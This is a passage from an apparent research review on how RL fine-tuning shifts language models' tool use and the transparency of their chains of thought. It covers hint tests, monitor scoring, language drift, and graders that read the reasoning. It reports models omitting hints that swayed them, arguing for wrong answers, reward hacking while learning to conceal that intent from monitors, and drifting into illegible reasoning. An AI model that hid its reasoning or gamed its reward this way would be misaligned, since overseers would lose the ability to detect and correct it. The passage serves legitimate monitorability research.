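Zeng and colleagues studied this process in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of tool use and then trained them with RLVR on mathematics problems. During RLVR, the number of turns in which the 7B model called a tool rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per AIME competition problem. The interpreter can be useful on these problems, so the rise alone does not prove that the extra tool use was wasteful.

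Zeng and colleagues' second experiment provides better evidence. They continued the training with a small penalty for tool calls. A correct answer lost 0.05 of its reward for each call, except that correct answers with the fewest calls kept the full reward. In tests on GSM8K and two years of AIME, the 7B model's average fell by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7 turns, while its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model made 60.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Most of the calls that the answer-only reward had encouraged were therefore unnecessary, at least for mathematics with a Python interpreter, the only setting they tested.

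Such a small price can work because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight correct rollouts make one call each, the rewards are 0.95 and 1. The standard deviation is then only 0.025, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as those between right and wrong answers on the hard question. On the hard question, where wrong answers earned −1 in this experiment, the same price lowers the push towards tools only from +2 to about +1.96. (Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions that every rollout solves. Much of the effect must therefore have come from questions that some rollouts failed.)

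### The same reward can end tool use

Hu and colleagues showed that the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning matter a great deal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, on three sets of 2,000 rollouts. In each set, 500 rollouts contained no tool calls, and the other 1,500 included zooming into an image or running Python code. Each of these tool-use rollouts contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers.

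| Calls in the tool examples | Stage | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Initiation rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | After SFT | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 1.2 |
| One | After RL | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 1.3 |
| Two or three | After SFT | 47.4% | 62.1% | 58.5% | 4.0 |
| Two or three | After RL | 67.7% | 70.6% | 20.8% | 3.0 |
| Four or more | After SFT | 43.5% | 63.5% | 50.6% | 5.6 |
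| Four or more | After RL | 66.2% | 68.9% | 5.4% | 6.3 |

The model trained on the most tool calls per example ended up using tools least often. After fine-tuning, access to tools lowered its accuracy by 20 points, so rollouts that avoided them probably earned more reward, and the model could improve quickly by not using them. In the rare cases where it did use tools, it still made about six calls. The three models had almost the same accuracy, so a leaderboard would not show that one used tools on three-quarters of the questions and another on one in twenty.

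Tool use can also collapse because the training questions do not require it. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to answer questions about long videos. The model receives still frames from the whole video and can call a tool to inspect shorter segments. After supervised fine-tuning, it averaged 2.5 calls per rollout, but within seven steps of ordinary GRPO the average had dropped almost to zero. The still frames were often enough to answer the question, so calling the tool brought no consistent advantage.

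Formatting errors also contributed. When the researchers sampled with randomness, as reinforcement learning requires, the model often wrote the wrong marker for a tool call or left its reasoning block unclosed. A malformed call may not run, in which case it cannot be credited for the evidence it would have found. Test accuracy changed little, rising on three of the six test sets and falling on the other three, by at most 1.3 points.

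The training environment can also affect whether a model makes tool calls one at a time or in parallel, with several calls in one message. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), Raj, Malik and colleagues trained a multilingual model in a simulated workplace where it read the result of each call before making the next. One version, which was also rewarded for following instructions in Indian languages, almost stopped making parallel calls. Its score on parallel tasks fell close to zero, while its accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose from 34% to 58%.

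The model could still make the missing calls. When the researchers gave it another turn, it did so in 95 of 96 cases. The new habit adds an extra exchange whenever two calls could have run together. Raj and colleagues suggest that the habit helps in interactive work and hinders agents that work alone. This version scored 26.9 points higher on a customer-service benchmark than another version from the same starting point, but 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The two versions differed in several parts of their training, so turn-taking may not be the cause of these differences in score. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the tests took place weeks apart.

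All these reversals occurred in small models with a few tools, though the multilingual model has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. The experiments show that whether training increases or decreases tool use depends on the model's starting habits, the questions and the format of the environment. They are not enough to predict how a leading developer's training will change tool use. In Zeng and colleagues' test, leading models averaged 0.53 calls per easy question, compared with 1.42 for smaller models trained with RLVR to use tools, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for this gap to isolate the effect of training.

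Higher accuracy after training with a tool does not show that the model has learned to use the tool well. Ma and colleagues trained two vision models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to use a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. More than 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when they tested the models without the tool. Models trained without the tool reached nearly the same tool-free accuracy as those trained with it.

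The training mainly reduced the harm from tool use. The tool caused fewer errors on questions the models could answer correctly alone, but the models became little better at using it to solve questions they still could not answer alone. The researchers inspected questions that the 7B model got wrong both before and after training. In a sample of 100 where the model had not called the tool, they judged that it should have done so in 82. In 99 cases where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52 and cropped the right area but still answered wrongly in 37.

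### Cutting needless calls without losing useful ones

A fixed penalty per call is simple, but it is the same for wasted and necessary calls. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a solution with one call lost little, while a solution with sixteen calls lost 0.8 of its reward. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, though this is a small difference on a test of 30 questions.

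In the same study, DPO on pairs of responses in which the preferred one reached the answer with fewer tool calls reduced a 32B model's calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls after this training, and its accuracy rose on one year of AIME but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the other.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, tried to make the price depend on the question. Their method, EAPO, addresses the lack of comparison that arises when every rollout calls a tool. Of the 16 rollouts for each question, at least two must work without tools. The method then multiplies each rollout's reward by:

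d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of rollouts that fail, c is the number of calls in the rollout, c_min is the smallest number in any correct rollout, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, one unnecessary call on a question that every rollout solves cuts the reward from 1 to 0.37. If only a quarter of the rollouts succeed, the same call cuts it to 0.84. The model can therefore explore with tools on hard questions without losing much reward.

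Across nine benchmarks, three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls when trained with EAPO than with GRPO, and scored 7% to 10% higher in relative terms. Some of the score improvement came from another part of EAPO, which changes how much individual tokens count in the training update.

EAPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls from 2.87 to 2.08 per question on questions that required searching, but calls on mathematics went from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still called a tool about once per GSM8K question, although the original model could solve 90% of them without one.

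Training can also suppress useful calls, which requires the opposite remedy. For the video model, Yang and colleagues varied the number of overview frames from 4 to 64, so that some questions were hard to answer without inspecting a segment. They also rewarded well-formed calls and properly closed reasoning. With both changes, accuracy was 0.1 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on all six test sets. The changes have to be combined, because varying the frames alone raised the average to 1.36 calls per rollout during training but left most of the formatting errors in place, and accuracy fell on some tests.

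With the full method, the model averaged 0.21 tool calls during training. In the final tests, which were run without random sampling, it called the tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every test set. How often a model calls a tool under one sampling setting may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it does so under another.

Hu and colleagues changed the training examples instead of the reward. In the set with four or more tool calls, the model wrote an average of 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the one-call set. They kept only the 16% of rollouts with the most reasoning per call and repeated them to match the original amount of training. After the same reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Access to tools then raised accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas before it had lowered it by 2.7.

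A random selection with a similar mix of tools, sources and lengths reached 68.4%, so the amount of reasoning accounts for only part of the gain. In another test, cutting about half of the reasoning before each call, while leaving the calls themselves unchanged, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. This suggests that the model learns something from the explanation of why a call is needed. However, the method requires developers to write or collect such explanations, and it has been tested on only one 7B model.

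### Trust in bad results

Calling a tool at the right moment does not help if the model accepts whatever comes back. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools and secretly altered the results. Search results named a plausible wrong answer, summaries from another language model contained a false claim, and a code interpreter returned wrong numbers. The adoption rate is how often the altered content reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

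| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Larger models were usually better at resisting false answers, but they still adopted some. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

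Deferring to a search engine can be reasonable, since a model's memory may be out of date and searching again would return the same planted answer. Deferring to a code interpreter on arithmetic is harder to justify. When two Qwen models reported the interpreter's wrong number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and in most of these cases it also contained the correct value. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user.

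Whether a model adopts a wrong number depends on the setting as well as the content. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the code interpreter, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The models were therefore able to reject such numbers, though the two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could use the tool.

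The researchers then tried to train three open models to resist false search results. Their SFT data included successful rollouts in which the model rejected a false result. For DPO, they paired a response that resisted a false result with one that accepted it. GRPO rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Each cell below gives the adoption rate, followed in brackets by accuracy when the search results were correct.

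| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% (92.8%) | 68.8% (94.5%) | 67.2% (95.5%) |
| SFT | 78.6% (90.7%) | 78.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (91.9%) |
| DPO | 78.4% (91.1%) | 67.4% (93.8%) | 66.1% (95.2%) |
| GRPO | 80.6% (92.1%) | 71.3% (94.7%) | 68.1% (95.5%) |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 points, and it also somewhat reduced accuracy on correct results. In a smaller Gemma model, distillation made both measures worse.

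Yang and colleagues did not test why the recipes failed, but their design suggests some reasons. A model needs independent knowledge to recognise a false result, and the 14 models in the main test answered only 55% of the search questions correctly from memory. Examples of resistance may teach a model to reject search results in general without teaching it which ones to reject. With GRPO, a question gives no training signal if every rollout accepts the false answer, which must happen often when adoption rates are near 70% or 80%. When the search results are correct, the reward favours accepting them. The training was also fairly small and used synthetic search results, so a larger effort might do better.

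Instructions in the prompt worked about as well as training, and sometimes better. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered their adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false search results further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct ones from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verification requires extra calls, so a developer who penalises every call to save money may train the model not to make the calls that would expose a bad result.

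## Transparent reasoning: what it means and how ordinary training moves it

Models that repeat a tool's false result rarely warn the user, even when their reasoning mentions the conflict. In those cases, someone reading the chain of thought could catch an error that the answer doesn't reveal. Catching errors this way depends on four properties of the chain of thought, which ordinary post-training can change even when no reward or example targets them.

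### Four properties that can come apart

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Legibility | A reader can understand the text |
| Coverage | The text contains the steps needed to reach the answer |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects what actually determined the output |
| Monitorability | A reader can tell from the text what the model is doing |

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics that score a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. If a user asks in English and the model reasons in Chinese, a complete proof scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes failed in the opposite way, giving an answer that its readable reasoning never mentioned.

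Reasoning can have perfect legibility and coverage and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model copies an answer from a leaked answer key and then writes out a correct textbook derivation. The derivation is easy to follow and includes every step, but it is not how the model got the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, for example when a model records its real steps in a shorthand that the reader cannot decode.

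Unfaithful reasoning text can still be monitorable. A coding agent might write that it will delete a test because the test is out of date, when it would have deleted any test that failed. The stated reason is false, but the reader learns of the deletion in time to stop it.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a network's full computation as a series of reasons, but legibility and coverage are easier to measure. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models on difficult benchmarks, counting only problems the model had solved. On easy problems a model may not need its written reasoning, and on failed ones the grade would partly measure confusion. The models scored between 97% and almost 100% for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. These scores are not evidence of faithfulness, because the derivation written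 to fit the answer key would also get full marks.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the cue probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

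In April 2025, Anthropic reported the results of this test for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for DeepSeek-R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

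Anthropic then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The researchers expected the model to rely more on its written reasoning and therefore to mention hints more often. Mention rates initially rose by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another. They then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

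Another experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, whether or not it mentioned the hints. The model learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer.

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it is doing. The low rates therefore show that a model can leave a simple influence out of its written reasoning. They do not show that it could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing any of it down.

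### Scoring a reader

A count of mentions ignores false alarms. Researchers therefore often give the chain of thought to a monitor, here a second language model that judges whether the hint influenced the answer, and multiply two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If the monitor catches 70% of the cued cases and clears 80% of the uncued ones, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A monitor that flags every case scores 0, as does one that flags none, because one of the two rates is 0. A monitor that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. Averaging the two rates would give all three of these useless monitors 0.5.

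The full calculation corrects for the fact that a model may give the hinted answer without any help from the hint. Suppose the model gives that answer in 80% of rollouts with the hint and 40% without it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the hinted answers, and the monitor is expected to flag only that half. If the monitor flags 35% of the hinted answers, its true positive rate is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. The true negative rate is the square root of the product of the rates for two groups, rollouts without the hint and rollouts in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer.

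*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is only an upper limit on the share of truly hint-driven answers that the monitor catches. In the example, the monitor might have flagged only answers that the model would have given without the hint, and more samples could not rule this out. The uncertainty disappears only when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

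### A gift that depends on the data

Earlier work had reported that monitorability often improves early in RLVR, although the reward does not target it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is. They used GRPO for 800 steps to train two small models that already wrote long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The training data had 5,000 problems each for mathematics, code and instruction following, and 3,600 for science. The instruction-following problems had requirements that a program can check. The reward combined task success with a small bonus for the correct format.

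At intervals during training, the researchers ran hint tests with wrong answers and used a larger Qwen model as the monitor to score the reasoning. The table gives both models' average changes in score on tests of science, code and general knowledge. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the score before training. The late gain is the change from that early peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
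|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and some of it was later lost when training used only mathematics. The method somewhat exaggerates the difference between early and later training, because scores fluctuate between checkpoints and choosing the best early one makes the early gain look larger and later progress look smaller. The averages also hide declines. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and much more on code.

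Instruction-following data seems to help most when combined with other data. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three types of data, then for 600 on instruction following. Compared with training without instruction-following data, the peak score rose from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model and from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B, though the two-stage runs were also 400 steps longer. Trained only on instruction-following data, the smaller model reached only 0.388, lower than with the mixture that excluded it.

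Neither skill at following instructions nor general capability explains the effect. Among models that had not trained on instruction-following data, those that followed instructions better were not reliably more monitorable. General capability was also weakly linked to monitorability, and the direction of the link varied. On mathematics, more capable checkpoints of the smaller model were more monitorable, while more capable checkpoints of Qwen3-4B were less monitorable.

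Xiong and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is sharpening, in which a model's choice of each next token becomes less random as training proceeds. Checkpoints with less randomness usually had higher monitorability. On medical questions, the correlation between randomness and monitorability was −0.82 for the smaller model. A narrower range of reasoning patterns may be easier for a monitor to follow. But the checkpoints come from the same training runs, so anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with anything that falls, whether or not one causes the other.

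The second mechanism concerns attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer drew less on the reasoning. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that pays more attention to the prompt may mention the hint more often without its reasoning having any more influence on the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason.

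They checked by altering the conclusion of a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on the hint test usually did well on this test too, which suggests a real connection between reasoning and answer. For the smaller model, results on the two tests matched well in mathematics but unevenly elsewhere.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, the smaller model's average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. The researchers suspect that successes on hard problems were too rare for the sharpening to occur. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, though accuracy rose slightly. Leading developers train on hard problems with long responses, so the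 early gains in these small models may not carry over to their models.

### Following a hint and leaving it out

A single score can hide changes in how often a model follows hints and how often its reasoning omits the hints it follows. If a model follows hints in 20% of rollouts and omits them from its reasoning in 43% of those, it follows a hint without mentioning it in 8.6% of all rollouts. A model that follows hints in 16% of rollouts and omits them in 54% of those has the same total, although its reasoning is less reliable when it follows a hint.

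Dhoot measured the two rates separately at four stages of Olmo 3's training. The test used 100 exam questions that the base model could usually answer, with 20 rollouts per question at each stage. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata. Gemini 3 Flash judged the reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Follows the wrong hint | Leaves it out when following |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 10% of rollouts | Most often of the four |
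| After SFT | Nearly twice as often as the base | 43% |
| After DPO | Slightly less than after SFT | Over 50% |
| After RLVR | Least often of the four | About as often as after DPO |

The base model's figure is mostly an artefact. In 85% of the rollouts counted as leaving out the hint, the text ran on for thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In others, the model answered before reasoning or did not reason at all.

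The later differences are more informative. After SFT, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and switched to that. After DPO, it more often changed a number or redefined a term to make the calculation produce the hinted option. After RLVR, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to cite another part of the metadata, such as the listed success rate, rather than the hinted answer itself. A developer who tracked only how often the model followed hints would have seen that rate fall, concluded that DPO and RLVR made the model safer in this respect, and missed that its reasoning had become less open.

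The omission rate covers only rollouts in which the model followed the hint, and that group changes during training. If a model learns to reject the hints it notices and discusses, the remaining cases will mostly be those in which it never mentioned the hint. The rise in omissions therefore need not mean that DPO taught the model to hide anything. Dhoot's comparison of the same questions across stages does not remove this selection effect. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar pattern, but both tests used one model family and one kind of hint.

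A different measure, also applied to Olmo 3, points the other way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests lose their signal as models stop falling for hints. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. If a model diagnoses heart disease and its explanation names the patient's age, a reader should be able to predict what happens when only the age changes. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

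gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. In Olmo 3, they rose through post-training at both model sizes, except in one step, where further SFT on short, direct replies lowered the gain. The largest reasoning model reached 34.3% after extended RLVR.

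The two results are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit an unusual influence on one answer. Mayne and colleagues mainly tested the explanations that models give to users, although their general finding also held for chains of thought. The hint test is closer to the task of an overseer looking for a specific hidden cause, while the prediction test is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how a model weighs symptoms.

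Results from models that read images are less encouraging. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often lowered faithfulness during training, even without misleading inputs. Here the judge checked whether the reasoning was correct and agreed with the final answer. Because the measures differ so much between studies, it makes little sense to ask whether RLVR improves transparency in general.

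### When the wording drifts

All these tests assume that the monitor can read the text, but training can also make the text harder to read. In language drift, a model's writing moves away from the way people use language. The results range from odd phrases to passages that no human reader can follow. In an example OpenAI published, a model reasoning about whether anyone would notice a forbidden use of code wrote that "they can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess what this means, but "vantage" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

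*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Emmons and colleagues scored R1's reasoning at 99% for legibility, so the result depends on the method. They graded only correct solutions, which may have excluded some of the least legible text.

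Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A passage quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reports invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis in a few training environments with long rollouts. The model typically switched back to ordinary language shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person, so a user who saw only the replies would have had no sign of the change. In the worst case, described in a caption that NashTech quotes, the model's reasoning on a card puzzle started in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible.

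### What the drift theorem proves

Sullivan and Koller, whose October 2026 theorem came up earlier, define drift as a distance between two probability distributions, one for human language and one for the model. For each prompt, it is the sum over all possible texts of:

P(text) × ln(P(text) / π(text))

P is the probability that a person would write the text, and π is the probability that the model would. If people write a certain solution 10% of the time and the model writes it only 0.1% of the time, that solution adds 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46. The term grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero.

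The proof for RLVR constructs an extreme model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, and then gives the best answer. It mixes this model with the starting model in gradually larger proportions. The expected reward never falls, since the answers only improve, but the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero and the drift grows without limit. SFT rules out such a path because its loss rises when the model gives too little probability to the example texts.

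The proof assumes that the model has some chance of producing any text, that vocabulary and text length are finite, and that training never lowers the expected reward or, for SFT, never raises the loss. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the final answer. The proof doesn't cover training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which some GRPO runs include.

Unbounded drift is only a possibility, and Sullivan and Koller themselves cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. A large distance also does not have to mean gibberish. A model that always wrote the same clear English solution to a given problem would be infinitely far from human language by this definition, because people would sometimes write something else. The limit for SFT depends on the examples and can be large. If a developer fine-tunes on reasoning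 from a model whose language has already drifted, the model being trained can learn that language while staying within its limit.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the best achievable reward. This too follows largely from the definition. Because people sometimes give wrong answers and a perfect model never does, the distance is infinite even if the reasoning text never changes. The theorem does not establish how much accuracy a developer would lose by keeping the reasoning readable. The loss could be negligible on some tasks, and Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment to measure it.

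Their experiment tested whether drift occurs in practice. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, once with SFT and once with RLVR, and repeated each run with five random seeds. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other small models predict the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The last column compares RLVR and SFT checkpoints of similar accuracy. A negative number means the RLVR text was less legible to those three models.

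| Model | Accuracy of first answer before training | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 32% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 24% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 63% | 79% | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing new questions after answering, so a large part of what it had to learn was to stop doing this. Llama and Gemma had to learn the task itself, and they were the only models whose language drifted. If drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, as Sullivan and Koller conclude, it should be worst on tasks that extend what models can do.

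Three models and one dataset are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the models differ in more than how new the task was to them. The drift was also mild. Given a question about a dog's $100 grooming with a 30% discount, the trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and still arrived at $70. A person can follow this easily. The readers were small models, which may have misread wording that a larger model would interpret correctly.

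The researchers also tested whether models with the same training could read one another's reasoning, by replacing the readers with copies of the same base model trained the same way with different random seeds. In both Llama and Gemma, the RLVR-trained models were worse at reading one another's reasoning than the SFT-trained ones, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. A developer who wants to monitor drifted reasoning therefore cannot assume that a copy trained with a different seed will be able to read it.

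## Training that rewards, shortens or repairs the written reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the reward depended on the answer, and the reasoning text changed as a side effect. Developers can also train the text directly by showing it to a grader, penalising its length, or rewarding text that helps a reader predict what the model will do.

### When the grader sees the reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. A grader that reads the chain of thought can lower the reward when the model admits to cheating there, but this can train the model to stop admitting it without training it to stop cheating. Suppose all eight rollouts in a GRPO group cheat, and four of them admit it. If the grader gives those four a reward of 0 and the other four a reward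 of 1, the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages sum to −4 over the rollouts that admit the cheating, which discourages admitting it, but they sum to zero over all eight, so there is no net push against the cheating itself.

Honest solutions help only partly. If two of the eight rollouts solve the problem properly, three cheat silently and three cheat and admit it, cheating gets a net push of about −1.5 and admitting it gets about −3.9.

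*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected reward hacking far more accurately than one that saw only its actions. But when training put direct pressure on the reasoning, models could quickly learn to hide their intent and keep hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that monitorability is "very fragile".

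Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. During training, features of solutions associated with reward hacking rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start.

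Google then removed "thought visibility", which seems to mean that the grader no longer saw the thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. The grader's access is the most likely cause of the change in the first run, although the evidence comes from only two runs. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished model whether a grader saw its reasoning during training, so they depend on what developers disclose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite OpenAI and Anthropic documents as evidence that leading developers avoid direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought. OpenAI nonetheless disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the chain of thought while training some models. It built a system to detect such grading, scanned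 earlier runs, and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the incident would have raised.

Even if no grader reads the reasoning, training can still change it. A length penalty changes the text without anyone reading it. Supervising only the outputs can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Anwar and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which such supervision led a model to conceal things in its reasoning, including on tasks it had not trained on.

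### What a length penalty removes

Reasoning tokens cost money, and developers such as DeepSeek openly penalise them. To measure the effect on transparency, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to give shorter responses to the science questions in GPQA. The penalty applied only when every rollout in a group was correct, and only to responses longer than the group's median:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

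Responses at or below the median length receive the full reward of 1. If the median is 1,000 tokens and the longest response has 3,000, a response of 2,000 tokens receives 0.5 and the longest receives 0.

A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rated the reasoning for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4, using the rubrics of Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

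| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by only 8%. Most of the missing text was therefore not needed to follow how the model reached its answer. But the cuts could also remove a statement that the model had guessed or relied on a hint without lowering the score much.

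### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore what the penalty had removed. Their reward treats reasoning as informative if it makes the model's own output easier to predict. For a prompt x, the model writes n rollouts, each with a reasoning text z and an output o. The algorithm compares the probability of an output after its own reasoning with the average probability of the same output after all n reasoning texts:

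reward for rollout i = (1 / tokens in oᵢ) × [ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) × Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

The average of this quantity over rollouts estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, per output token. Mutual information is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

In a group of four rollouts, if a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because swapping one reasoning text for another doesn't change the output's probability. The method needs few extra samples, since GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each prompt.

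A complete and honest chain of thought can therefore receive no reward. If the model works out in every rollout that 17 × 3 is 51 and replies with just that number, no reasoning text predicts the reply better than the others. *Learning to Be Monitored* also argues that rewarding mutual information can encourage details unrelated to what a monitor is looking for. For example, a model might describe the layout of its answer but not say why it chose that answer.

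A model could also raise its average reward by making clear reasoning clearer without improving its worst reasoning. To prevent this, the method caps rewards within each group at the 75th percentile, so differences among the most informative quarter have no effect on training.

### Keeping the meaning of the words

Reasoning can have high mutual information with a model's output and still not be readable to humans. A model could learn a code in which "start with the edge cases" means that it will hard-code the expected test results. The phrase would predict the output well, but a human reader would misunderstand it.

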